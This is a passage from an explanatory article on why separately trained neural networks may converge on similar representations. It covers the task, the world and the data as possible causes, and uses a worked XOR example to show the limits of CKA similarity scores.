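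The structure of a task could also make networks converge. If the task allows few good solutions, networks with the same objective should agree even when their data and designs differ, and should agree most when they succeed. Networks that learn modular addition converge on the same broad method even though they have no outside world to represent, so a task alone can produce some convergence. Usama and Chang found a hint of this effect in language models. On mathematics problems, CKA was 0.89 for those that most models solved and 0.76 for those that most models failed. Across all four kinds of problem, however, CKA was lower for the solved problems (0.830) than for the failed ones (0.897). They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

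Separately trained networks may converge because they all learn the structure of the same world. If so, models with different designs, objectives and kinds of data should agree in detail, and agree more as they improve. Huh and colleagues found that the arrangement of colours implied by neighbouring pixels in photographs resembled the arrangement in language models, and that both resembled human perception. However, the language models learned from text written by people who can see colours. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models using an asymmetric measure of similarity and found that they converge towards language. Models may therefore be converging on the way people describe the world.

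Data about atoms depends less on human description than text does. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven models of interatomic forces organise atomic environments in very similar ways, despite their different designs and data. This suggests that shared data and architecture don't fully explain convergence, but the similarity could still come from the task, which is of the same kind for all seven models. To test whether the task or the structure of the world is responsible, researchers could simulate a world whose rules they control and train one model on pictures of it and another on, say, simulated touch, with different objectives and no events in common. If changing the rules changed how both models organise their representations in the same way, that would support the structure of the world as the explanation.

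Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with enough data, networks trained with two different objectives learn the same ordering of distances between inputs but not the same distances. If real networks behave similarly, the data might determine which inputs are neighbours, while the objective determines how far apart they are.

### The same arrangement from different circuits

Two networks can arrange inputs similarly and still use different circuits. Suppose two small networks compute XOR, the task Méloux and colleagues used, for inputs x and y. Network A adds two neurons, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x), which detect the two cases where only one input is on. Network B uses ReLU(x + y), which counts the inputs that are on, and subtracts twice ReLU(x + y − 1), which cancels the count when both are on.

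| x, y | A's neurons | B's neurons | Result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The results are identical, so their CKA is 1, but the CKA between the two pairs of neurons is only 0.04. A researcher who compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score would report a perfect match between networks that use different methods.

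Even if two networks' activations matched at every layer, the networks might not use the same circuit. Suppose every cow in a set of test images stands on grass and no other image contains grass. Both networks might compute features for the animal's shape and for grass, but one might use shape to detect cows while the other uses grass. Their activations could still be identical on every test image. Only an unusual image, such as a cow on a beach, would reveal the difference. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation is about and that a high score may reflect a spurious correlation rather than a shared concept.

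*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that representation and function can also change independently in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps. In the simplest case, a network computes W₂W₁x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix V, replacing W₁ with VW₁ and W₂ with W₂V⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but can greatly distort the hidden representation. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the outputs but not the hidden representation.

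Networks have less of this freedom if they must keep working when their weights change slightly at random. Braun and colleagues found that such networks need task-specific representations, but that performing well on new inputs does not require them. Real networks may therefore look alike partly because training favours robust solutions.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar in a strict sense, meaning they are equally useful for reconstructing the whole input, they are also similar for every task derived from that input. But this result concerns information that someone could extract from the representations, which the networks may not use.

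Usama and Chang's comparison of language models suggests that their representations are most similar before the models start to produce an answer. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The later layers may differ because the models reason differently, but they also have to convert their results into predictions over different vocabularies. Comparing models with the same tokenizer would help separate these causes, but finding out which circuits produce the answers would still require activation patching.
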